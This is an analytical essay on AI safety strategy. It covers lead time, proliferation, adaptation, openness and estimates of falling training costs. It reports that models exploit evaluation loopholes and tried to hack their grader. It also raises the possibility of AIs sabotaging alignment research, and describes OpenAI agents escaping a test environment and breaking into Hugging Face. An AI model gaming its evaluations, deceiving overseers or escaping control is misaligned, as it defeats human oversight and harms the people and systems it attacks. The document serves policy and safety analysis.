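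Some sceptics expect AI to help even less because alignment may depend on long chains of thought, in which each insight builds on the last. Ten thousand workers can't do the tenth step before someone has finished the ninth. In the worked example, bringing the risk down to 5 percent takes 4.6 years at ordinary speed. If AI can't shorten half of that work, the job takes at least 2.3 years, however fast the rest goes. Finishing in nine months is possible only if the part that AI can't shorten is less than about 16 percent of the total, and finishing in two months only if it is less than 4 percent.

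Supporters can reply that AI thinks faster than people, so it could also get through a long chain of thought in less time. This helps only if people can trust conclusions they haven't worked through themselves. They often can when an experiment has a clear result, but they may need months to judge a new theory of what makes an AI trustworthy, and a scheming AI could make the argument look better than it is. The roadmap proposes training AIs that are trustworthy enough to judge such work without people, but researchers must first find out whether the training worked, which is one of the problems they wanted help with.

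Tests of AI models have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when someone is testing them and exploit loopholes in evaluations. According to Amodei, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the program that graded them. A company might therefore use up its lead on safety work without knowing whether that work had succeeded.

Plans that rely on AI to do alignment research also tend to need many things to go right. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* examines Google's plan from April 2025 and lists eight conditions that must all hold for the plan to work. If each condition has a 90 percent chance of holding, and they are independent, the chance that all eight hold is 43 percent. The conditions may instead rise or fall together, which would make the plan's chance of working higher than that. More time would help researchers discover which conditions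 are failing and prepare alternatives.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI doing much of the work. The American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks is needed, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei claims only that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, although he also says the right choices can make it very small. They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is.

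Some of the people who first described this kind of slowdown in detail now want much more time. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In one ending the company races on, and in the other it slows down. The forum post *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* explains that the outcome depends on whether people catch the AIs sabotaging alignment research. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, MIRI considers only the race ending realistic and criticizes the slowdown ending for containing many "wildly optimistic miracles".

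The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* was a forecast, not a recommendation. The group's recommendation, *AI 2040*, describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan doesn't rely on a company's lead. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Kokotajlo considers loss of control more likely than not under current race conditions. He thinks progress would be too fast and the AIs' work too complex for people to understand.

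A lead of months is still useful. If no agreement comes and rivals carry on, a company that spends nine months on safety is better off than one that spends none. In the worked example, with AI doubling the speed of the work, the nine-month pause lowers the risk of failure by 26 percentage points. But the remaining 24 percent risk of catastrophe is a poor result if governments could have provided more time.

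### Whether staying ahead shortens the lead

To have a lead it can use for safety, a company must build powerful AI faster than its rivals, which can push them to go faster too. Holden Karnofsky's *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists successful but careful AI projects as one of four ways to reduce the danger, along with alignment research, information security, and standards with monitoring. It notes that many people who worry about AI assume such projects do more harm than good.

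Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He defends it with what he calls a "race to the top", in which a leading company makes good practices attractive to others. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few such conversations. In a recent public example, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI then said it would do the same.

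Mowshowitz objects that this strategy makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards good practices. That is a bad trade if even the best company's practices are inadequate, as he thinks they are. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks the effect is weaker.

A rough calculation shows how much faster safety work must go during a lead to justify the race. Suppose a company's racing causes careless rivals to reach a dangerous capability two years sooner, and the company gets there six months before them. If it had stayed out of the race, researchers would have had two and a half years from that same date for ordinary safety work before the rivals arrived. With the lead, they have six months, so the work must go five times as fast to achieve as much. If the race brings the rivals forward by only three months, the work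 need only go 1.5 times as fast.

This comparison omits the risk of staying out. Another company would then lead, and it might not use the extra research or stop when its system looked dangerous. A careful leader is therefore most valuable when its rivals would race anyway and be much less careful. It is least valuable when it enters a contest that was previously slow, or when the company otherwise in front would have been equally careful.

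A second careful company can make things worse if it is close behind the leader, because the leader may feel too threatened to slow down, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. But if the two agree to stop at the same point and can check that the other has stopped, neither has to fear the other. They can then use their whole lead over the nearest company that wouldn't stop to work on safety.

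## The case that wider access sets no deadline

Proposals for a pivotal act, a halt or a pause by the leaders all rest on the worry that each new capable actor makes a catastrophe more likely. Sceptics agree that new actors will keep arriving but doubt that researchers have to finish alignment before they do. Some expect the leaders to stay far enough ahead to protect everyone else, some expect society to build defences in time, and some think that many capable actors are safer than a few. These three groups reject different parts of the claim that wider access sets a deadline.

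### The leaders get more for their money too

The argument about leaders starts from the model by Pilz and colleagues, though they draw a less reassuring conclusion from it than a sceptic would. Their main example of falling costs is image recognition. Training a program to reach 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Language models have become cheaper to train too. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

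Cheaper training lets more actors train the same program (the access effect). But a developer that still had $1,000 in 2021, enough to train the old program 200 times, could instead train a much more accurate one (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues imagine three kinds of actor to show how the two effects work together. Large investors spend heavily to advance the frontier, secondary actors such as smaller AI companies have moderate budgets, and individuals and academics have very little. A model gains "Capability X" when its performance passes a threshold. The large investor reaches it first, the secondary actor follows after further efficiency gains, and eventually an individual can afford it. In Heim and Pilz's version, from *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, the large investor has already reached a more dangerous capability,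 Y, by the time the secondary actor reaches X.

Suppose, as a rough model, that the leader spends *R* times as much as a follower, both budgets stay constant, and the cost of a given performance falls by a factor of *c* each year. The follower is then always ln(*R*)/ln(*c*) years behind. The ImageNet figures imply a *c* of about 3.8, so a follower with a two-hundredth of the leader's budget would stay four years behind. If the leader doubled its spending every year and the follower didn't, the follower would match what the leader achieves four years from now about six years after the leader did.

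Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, over 20 times as much as GPT-3. Large investors can also attract top researchers, keep their best methods secret and design their own chips, which widens their lead.

In its strongest form, the argument is that the leader has every new dangerous capability before anyone else does. It can test its model, warn governments and use the model for defence, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Even if better models stopped being more useful, the leader could still run more copies than a small group, and run them faster. Someone who makes this argument accepts premises 2 and 3 of the time-limit claim, that more and weaker actors will keep arriving, but rejects premise 5, that the other actors can't stop one careless actor's system or contain the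 damage.

However, the performance effect does not delay the followers. It protects people only if the leader's newer systems can counter the older capability, and whether they can depends on the capability. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very good model of proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. A defender may also need access to sensitive computer networks or private messages. Companies may have little reason to build defences unless governments pay for them.

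The leader's advantage can also shrink. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer brings any useful improvement on that task, and small developers can catch up. Other tasks may have similar performance ceilings, and strongly diminishing returns to spending would have much the same effect. A leader also loses its advantage if it publishes its model weights or someone steals them.

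Pilz and colleagues add that the gap could narrow if leaders put safety ahead of new capabilities. This conflicts with the moderate plan, because a leader that pauses to work on safety uses up the lead it would need to defend everyone else.

They therefore expect dangerous capabilities to become widely available in time, and want governments to prepare. Heim and Pilz call the time before others catch up a "critical period" and say governments may sometimes need to "buy time", for example by limiting irresponsible actors' access to computing power. Pilz and colleagues think a joint pause by developers would probably work only while few actors have the capability. They also expect that if some models are impossible to control, the spread of capability will greatly increase the risk that someone eventually builds one, even if the leaders hold back, which is close to Yudkowsky's view.

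The argument also assumes that the leader is careful. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, one of the largest investors, broke into Hugging Face. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it. If a leader loses control of its best system, the performance effect makes things worse, because nobody else has a stronger system to stop it with.

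A leader also can't rely on an AI for defence if it can't control that AI. So even if this argument succeeds, the leader still needs alignment by the time it uses its strongest systems to protect others. The argument would remove only the later deadline, which depends on when a careless follower arrives.

### Building defences before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that AI could make it far easier to attack infrastructure or release new biological weapons, that some people will try, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must keep models with these capabilities out of most people's hands indefinitely.

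Toner's reason is the access effect. A fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the power grid, needs less hardware every year, so governments trying to control it have to watch more and more people. If a policy instead targets the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems at the time, governments can keep watching a small number of sites, because those systems always need enormous computing clusters. Toner compares controlling a fixed capability to a world in which a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

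She wants governments to use the "adaptation buffer" instead of trying to stop the spread. The buffer is the time between a clear forecast that AI will have a dangerous capability and the wide availability of models that have it. In that time, governments could help infrastructure operators improve their security, and software companies could build the best models into defensive tools. To prepare for biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and fund antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Most of these measures don't require AI.

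Suppose a defence takes three years to build, and a capability spreads two years after the leader reaches it. If work starts when the leader gets there, people have no protection for a year. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer through better forecasts and limited delays in releasing open models. If trials revealed the capability six months earlier and developers held back open versions for six months longer, the defence would be ready in time. So the lag still sets a deadline, but mostly for public health officials and security engineers.

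*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general account of adaptation. It distinguishes measures that change which AI capabilities exist and who has them from measures that reduce the harm once a capability has spread. Its examples show that society can reduce harm at several points.

| Purpose of the measure | Terrorists use AI to attack infrastructure | People lose control to AI decision-makers |
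|---|---|---|
| Avoidance: make the dangerous use less likely | Detect and prosecute attackers | Limit automation of high-stakes decisions |
| Defence: keep the use from causing harm | Use AI to find and patch software flaws | Require human oversight and audits |
| Remedy: limit the consequences of the harm | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid | Remove harmful AI decision-makers from their posts |

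Bernardi and colleagues point out that British society has adapted to dangers such as road traffic and smoking, but that measures against smoking came decades after people understood the harm. AI develops much faster, and some of its harms may be irreversible.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a model often lacks the information to identify a harmful request, such as whether a persuasive email is for marketing or fraud. The best defences are therefore email filters, secure browsers and staff training, which work whichever model the attacker used. By contrast, a policy that keeps dangerous models scarce can fail suddenly if someone leaks the weights or finds a cheaper way to train.

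Narayanan and Kapoor develop the point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. These programs became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. They think AI could follow the same pattern, but they don't expect a smooth transition. They warn that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the US government has done little to change this.

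Others have made similar proposals. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) describes a "digital immune system", in which AI learns what normal activity looks like and responds to anything unusual before people notice it. *You Can't Export Control the Future* (International Center for Law & Economics) predicts that the main task will shift from denying adversaries computing power to making systems harder to misuse, as in fraud prevention.

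In all of these proposals, premise 5 is false for deliberate misuse, because society can contain the damage from a careless or hostile actor. The total risk in the worked example stays constant only if defences improve as fast as the number of actors grows, which is much harder if that number doubles every year than every decade.

### When the system itself is the danger

Toner says her argument doesn't cover AI takeover. Societies have long experience with people misusing new tools but none with machines more capable than people, so she is much less confident that adaptation would work against such machines.

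The two dangers may need different defences. A criminal with a powerful model still has to buy materials, learn practical skills and avoid arrest, and many of the proposed measures make those steps harder. An uncontrolled system could make many copies of itself, look for a way around each new defence and wait until it found one. Police can stop a criminal with an arrest, but finding one copy of a program doesn't remove the others. Adaptation also tends to rely on people improving their defences after an attack. If premise 1 is right that nobody gets a second try, they can't learn from the failure that matters most.

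Narayanan and Kapoor dispute premise 1. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that it's uncertain whether the true risk is above zero and that research could settle this. They expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has behaved reliably in less important ones. If a robot broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips as fast as possible, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it controlled anything important.

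They also consider deception by AI an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals, and better AI can help them detect deception. If a system still misbehaved, the defences against misuse would provide some protection.

The Hugging Face attack counts against part of this argument. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, so the attack didn't depend on anyone trusting them with important work. An article in Lawfare similarly criticises rules that focus on releasing models, since some of the most serious future risks might come from systems that companies use internally. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. A developer that loses control of its own system can too, and in that case there may be no adaptation buffer.

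But the aftermath of the attack does fit the case for adaptation. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had replaced the affected passwords and access keys, tightened its controls, and changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a staff member within minutes. People noticed the attack and improved their defences, as Toner and others would hope. This response is weak evidence about what would happen with a system capable enough to keep people from noticing an attack.

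How fast AI changes the world also matters. In slides for a talk based on the essay, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades" and thinks preparations for catastrophic risks are "on track". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post, objects that gradual effects so far don't show that AI is like earlier technologies. It adds that controlling AI may require technical breakthroughs, but still supports strengthening defences quickly. Toner is pessimistic about a scenario in which several new threats, economic disruption and a possible loss of control all arrive within a few years.

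Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to loss of control, but only as an illustration. One defence they list is a large investment in making AI systems act as people wish, even where people can't supervise them effectively. Because this is alignment research, adapting to this danger in time means finishing alignment in time, so the original deadline still applies.

### Openness as protection

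Supporters of open models question whether each additional actor with capable AI adds to the danger. They argue that wide access lets people defend themselves, find faults in AI systems and resist anyone who tries to control the technology.

The Hugging Face attack gave them an example. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the company couldn't defend itself with the best American models because the Trump administration had made developers limit the models' cybersecurity abilities before release. It used Chinese models instead. Nvidia then launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 40 companies and other organisations that promised to share open tools for protecting software and AI agents. Platformer considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort against limits on open models. Even so, the attack shows that restrictions meant to stop attackers can also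 make it harder for victims to defend themselves.

Openness may also help safety research. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies can build leading models, only their employees will have the deep access that some of this research needs. With open weights, outsiders can examine a model, modify it and test the developer's claims. In the model of waiting and acting, having more researchers could raise *s*, the speed of safety work, and followers could learn from their findings. Relying on a few models also creates common weak points. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the 2000s, when computer worms could spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

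They also object to concentrated control itself. They worry most about people who use AI for their own ends, including already powerful governments and companies. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* predicts that restrictions would escalate, because each would gain only a few months' delay. A government might start by restricting chips, then ban open weights, and eventually require approval for every new model or limit where researchers can travel. They point out that the United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later withdrew the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

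If defenders with open models can stop attackers, premise 5 is false. If outside research makes careless developers' systems safer, premise 4, that one of these actors will eventually run an unaligned system, becomes less likely. The objection to concentrated power counts against the conclusion that somebody must end the danger from everyone else's projects, because whoever could do that would be a danger too. Scher and colleagues share the fear of concentrated power but see it as a reason for a halt.

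The case for openness addresses the problem of a careless leader better than the other arguments do, because it doesn't require anyone to trust the leader. But outsiders can study only what a company publishes, and OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing. Evaluators embedded in the company could look for that kind of problem without the company releasing the weights to the public.

Wider access is a weaker answer to the risk of uncontrolled systems. If an open model is misaligned in a way nobody has noticed, every copy has the same flaw, so the copies can't serve as independent checks on each other. The Windows computers in Narayanan and Kapoor's own comparison share flaws in much the same way. Equal access also protects people poorly where attack is easier than defence.

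Narayanan and Kapoor concede that encouraging open-source AI could "risk unleashing out-of-control superintelligence". They recommend promoting it cautiously for now and being ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. But nobody can take back published weights, so a change of course would affect only later models. Policymakers would have to recognise the danger before someone published the first model that posed it.

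One compromise is to delay or restrict access to advanced models. Toner sees value in companies keeping the most advanced models private, with open equivalents appearing months or years later. Pilz and colleagues would give the weights of advanced models only to responsible researchers. Both approaches would let outsiders do some of the safety work while limiting the spread of capability, but companies or governments would still decide who gets access, and supporters of openness want to avoid that kind of control.

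## How fast the cost of a given capability falls

How fast a capability gets cheaper after someone first reaches it helps determine how long a cap on training compute can hold, how soon a small company can afford what only the leader can afford now, and how long defenders have to prepare. Estimates of catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the training compute a capability needs, range from about 3-fold to 60-fold. Researchers largely agree on how fast chips improve, so nearly all the disagreement is about how fast training methods and data improve.

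### Two ways to measure the fall

Anson Ho, who reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026, calls the simpler method "lines on a graph". A researcher picks a score on some test, finds each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and plots compute against release date. The slope of the line through these points gives the yearly fall in the compute needed. If one model reaches the score with 10^24 FLOP and another reaches it a year later with 10^23, the fall is 10-fold a year.

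This method assumes very little about how AI works, but each line usually has only a handful of points, so one unusual model can distort it. Ho's example is OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, a 5-fold gain in a month would compound to about 240 million-fold in a year.

The statistical method uses all the models, including inefficient ones, and fits one equation to them. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, apply it to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. If *y* is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and *C* is its training compute, their equation is

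ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 log₁₀ *C* + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the left side. The period effect measures how much better models became at the same compute, whoever built them. From the first period in the data to the last, it added as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would have. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so this shared progress was equivalent to increasing compute roughly 3.5-fold a year.

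However, an equation can have the wrong form. Ho says that one of his papers assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods and data at any given time, which is clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that correcting this could lower the estimated rate by up to a factor of nine.

Some problems affect both methods. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and tests become too easy for new models within a few years. Developers can also train for the tests, which raises scores more than real ability. Most estimates mainly cover pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They capture less of post-training, the later stages that teach the model to follow instructions or reason at length.

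Mertens and colleagues also measured one case directly. In January 2023, the most efficient model from a major developer needed about 10^23.1 FLOP to score 15 percent on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for lucky guesses. By March 2025 at the latest, another needed only 10^21.4, a 50-fold fall, or at least 6-fold a year. If small developers are included, the fall is close to 8,000-fold, or at least 35-fold a year. The same data can therefore support a rate of 3.5-fold a year for progress that everyone shared, or more than 35-fold a year for the most efficient model anyone built.

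### The main estimates

The best-known figure, a 3-fold fall each year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and several colleagues, which studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a fall of about 2.7-fold a year. The interval corresponds to the 2- to 6-fold range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but a later calculation with updated data widened the range to 1.5- to 64-fold. The study is now mostly of historical interest because its data end before developers began training models to reason at length.

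In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), Aaron Scher looked at newer models, from 2023 to 2025. He used the lines-on-a-graph method with an index that averages ten tests, and drew a separate line for every five points on the index. The median line falls 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the lines he trusts more falls 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. He expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 200-fold.

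Scher checked the result against two models from the Chinese developer Qwen. The later one came out 7.5 months after the earlier one, used about an eleventh of the training compute and did better on the tests. At that pace, the training compute needed for a given capability would fall more than 45-fold a year.

Ho's best guess for Epoch AI is that the training compute needed for a given capability, including post-training, falls 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold. He considers any exact figure unreliable and gives most weight to the finding, from several different approaches, that it falls several-fold a year. As a further check, he compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model that took about the same training compute but scores much higher, which suggests a fall of only 2- to 5-fold a year.

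The table adds two studies from 2025 that Ho lists, one by Ho and colleagues and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
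| Scher for MIRI, 2025 | Catch-up, including some post-training gains | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | Progress shared by all developers | about 3.5-fold | – |
| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Agreement between estimates can be misleading too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score with a finished model falls 5- to 10-fold a year, or about 3-fold after removing the effects of competition and cheaper chips. The second figure matches the 3-fold estimate for training, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects that *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running models, which can fall for other reasons.

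### Whether Scher's estimate is too high

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, criticised Scher's estimate in an online discussion. He first suspected that the result came mainly from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models can easily improve on that efficiency. When Scher repeated the calculation without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah then withdrew that claim.

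Shah still thought the method overestimated progress. Later models are more likely to have been trained with the tests in mind, and their training data may contain some of the questions. They are also more likely to reason at length before answering, which improves their scores without much extra training but makes each answer more expensive. Scher accepted the points about tests as important limitations.

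They disagreed more about reasoning. Scher argued that someone trying to cause a catastrophe would care little about the cost of running the model, since most tasks cost very little compared with their budget. Shah replied that current models are far from able to do catastrophic tasks, and that running costs matter for the hardest useful tasks they can do now. In Scher's own Qwen example, the later model took far less compute to train but produced about seven times as much text on the tests, and he estimated that testing it cost about $38 instead of $3.40.

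Shah also pointed out that the rates ranged from 2-fold a year at one level to 30,000-fold at another. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact number, but thought the results clearly favoured a rate well above 3-fold a year.

Scher and Shah ended up fairly close. Shah agreed that 3-fold is too low for catch-up progress. Both predicted how much less compute the most efficient model would need in September 2026 to match a DeepSeek model from a year earlier. Scher expected a 20-fold fall and Shah about 13-fold, though Shah thought this comparison would overstate the progress that matters. Ho's 10-fold is therefore a reasonable middle value for a well-informed developer.

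### Better data and help from stronger models

If progress were 10-fold a year, it would total about a million-fold over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two models don't look that different in design. He thinks better data explains much of the gap. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but they now select pages carefully and add text written by other models. Ho credits this argument to Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge also sees signs that changes in methods have recently begun to contribute more.

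An experiment described in *pretraining progress is mostly data* separated the effects of model design and data by comparing older and newer versions of each. The older dataset had only about 9 billion tokens, or pieces of words, from web pages linked on Reddit. The newer ones draw on the whole internet, and some developers use a program that predicts which pages will improve a model. On a simple reading, most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data, though the essay calls this reading naive. Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that methods improve only about 1.6-fold a year if the data and model size stay fixed.

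Developers can also train a small model to copy a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's ability with 3 percent of the original's training compute. Estimates normally include only the copy's compute, so they show a roughly 30-fold reduction that was possible only because someone had already trained the original.

A small actor's costs depend on whether it can get the data or the stronger model. Public datasets help everyone. But if the leaders keep their best data private and stop others from copying their models, costs may fall much more slowly for outsiders than the published rates suggest. Knowledge inside companies also matters. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft, the most efficient major developer in their data, gets about 60 times as much from its training compute as a typical small developer.

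### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Most estimates assume that a better method saves large and small developers the same proportion of their compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models of different designs. They define a function *f* so that if the old method needs *C* operations to reach some performance, the new one needs *C*/*f*(*C*). The assumption holds if *f* is constant, but if *f* rises with *C*, larger developers save a larger proportion.

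In experiments published in November 2025, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design, at about 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10^16. Most of the other changes tested gave small savings that stayed the same at every scale.

Their results imply a total gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM when extended to 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data account for about 91 percent of that gain, measured in orders of magnitude. The extrapolation is huge, since their largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. They also took their figures for some other improvements from earlier studies.

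*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern. On a small version of GPT-2, three methods that work at any scale together cut compute about 3.5-fold. Methods that need large scale can cut it 10- to 50-fold or more, but may look useless in small experiments. The paper's experiments also used only small models, and it relied partly on earlier studies to identify which methods need scale.

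Projecting a measured rate far into the future is risky because scale-dependent methods help less on smaller training runs. If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, a follower that trains with 10^25 would still get most of the benefit of these methods. By the time the requirement had fallen to 10^20, they would help much less, so the fall should slow down. Barnett warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The compute requirement might fall 10-fold a year for several years and still never reach that point.

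Past gains may also be a poor guide to future ones. Transformers appear to improve relative to LSTMs every year, even without new inventions, because developers train bigger ones. A follower that already uses transformers can't save compute by switching to them.

Even so, large savings are possible below about 10^23 FLOP, where Mertens and colleagues found their 50-fold fall among models that developers actually trained. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) agrees that progress so far has favoured large training runs, but suggests that developers under a long-term limit on compute might find methods that make better use of small ones. A treaty that capped training compute could therefore encourage research that makes the cap less effective.

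### When small budgets catch up in quality

The estimates so far concern a fixed capability. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues ask how far a developer with a small, constant budget will fall behind a leader whose budget keeps growing. They measure performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If *C* is training compute in FLOP, the loss is

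*L*(*C*) = 1070 *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. As a model approaches that limit, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less.

The small developer always spends $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP at the start. Each year, better chips increase the number of operations it can buy 1.4-fold, and better methods increase efficiency 2.8-fold. Its effective compute, which is its operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency, therefore grows 3.9-fold a year. The leader gets the same improvements and also raises its spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year.

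| Years | Loss with a constant $1,000 | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.26 | 2.08 | 0.18 |
| 3.3 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

The gap grows at first because the leader improves faster. It then shrinks because the leader gets close to the floor while the small developer still has room to improve. The paper gives a formula for the turning point. If *g*ₕ, *g*ₐ and *g*ᵢ are the yearly growth factors for chips, methods and investment, and α is the exponent 0.155, it comes after

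*t* = (1/(α ln *g*ᵢ)) × ln[ln(*g*ₕ*g*ₐ*g*ᵢ)/ln(*g*ₕ*g*ₐ)]

years, which is about 3.3 with these values. An older estimate of α, 0.057, moves the turning point to nine or ten years. The clock starts when the small budget was enough for a leading model, which for $1,000 was in 2017.

Gundlach and colleagues use the term "governance window" for the period when large organisations are far ahead. During this period, rules can target a few developers, and trusted organisations can learn to handle powerful models safely before everyone has them. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that small groups could use the period to gain power. They suggest that a safe organisation could get more time for safety research by investing faster, because it would reach powerful systems much earlier than ordinary users.

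In their formulas, the extra time comes from the leader reaching the capability sooner. If a capability needs a million times the effective compute of the starting model, the leader reaches it after 5.2 years and the small developer after 10.1, so the window is 4.9 years. If the leader instead raises its spending 10-fold a year, it arrives after 3.8 years and the window grows to 6.3, but the small developer still arrives after 10.1. If the extra investment also speeds up shared methods, from 2.8- to 3.5-fold a year, the small developer arrives after 8.7 years. The window is then 5.1 years, only 0.2 years longer than the original, and it closes 1.4 years sooner. Faster investment therefore helps mainly if safety researchers need the powerful system itself to work on, and if the leader can keep its methods private.

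A small difference in loss can also matter a lot. A model that gets each step of a task right 80 percent of the time completes five steps without a mistake 33 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for a model that gets each step right 70 percent of the time. Gundlach and colleagues add that small advantages may be decisive when systems compete directly, and that models that learn from their own experience may go far beyond predicting human text. In their evidence from real models, cheap models have been catching up on tests, but a comparison by number of parameters is inconclusive.

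The model also assumes that better methods help both developers equally, which is doubtful if many methods work best at large scale. If the small developer's methods improved only 1.6-fold a year, the gap after ten years would be 0.23, larger than the peak in the original calculation. The small developer would still catch up eventually, but much later.

### From rates to dates

Estimates of how fast chips improve differ much less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses 1.3-fold a year for computing power per dollar, *Meek Models* uses 1.4, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives about 1.5 as the average over six decades. If better methods and data cut the compute needed by a factor of *g* each year, and chips improve 1.4-fold, the cost of training falls by a factor of 1.4 × *g*. The number of years until it has fallen by a factor of *R* is

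*T* = ln(*R*)/ln(1.4 × *g*)

The table, calculated for this reference, starts from a capability that costs $10 billion in training compute today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until it costs $100 million | Years until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 3-fold | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 10-fold | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 20-fold | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 60-fold | 1.0 | 2.1 |

The highest and lowest headline estimates, 60-fold and 3-fold, differ by a factor of 20, but the times they imply for the cost to fall to $100 million differ only by a factor of about 3. Scher's whole interval, from 2- to 200-fold, gives times between ten months and four and a half years. The chip estimate matters less, since at 3-fold, using 1.3 or 1.5 for chips instead of 1.4 changes the time by about two months either way.

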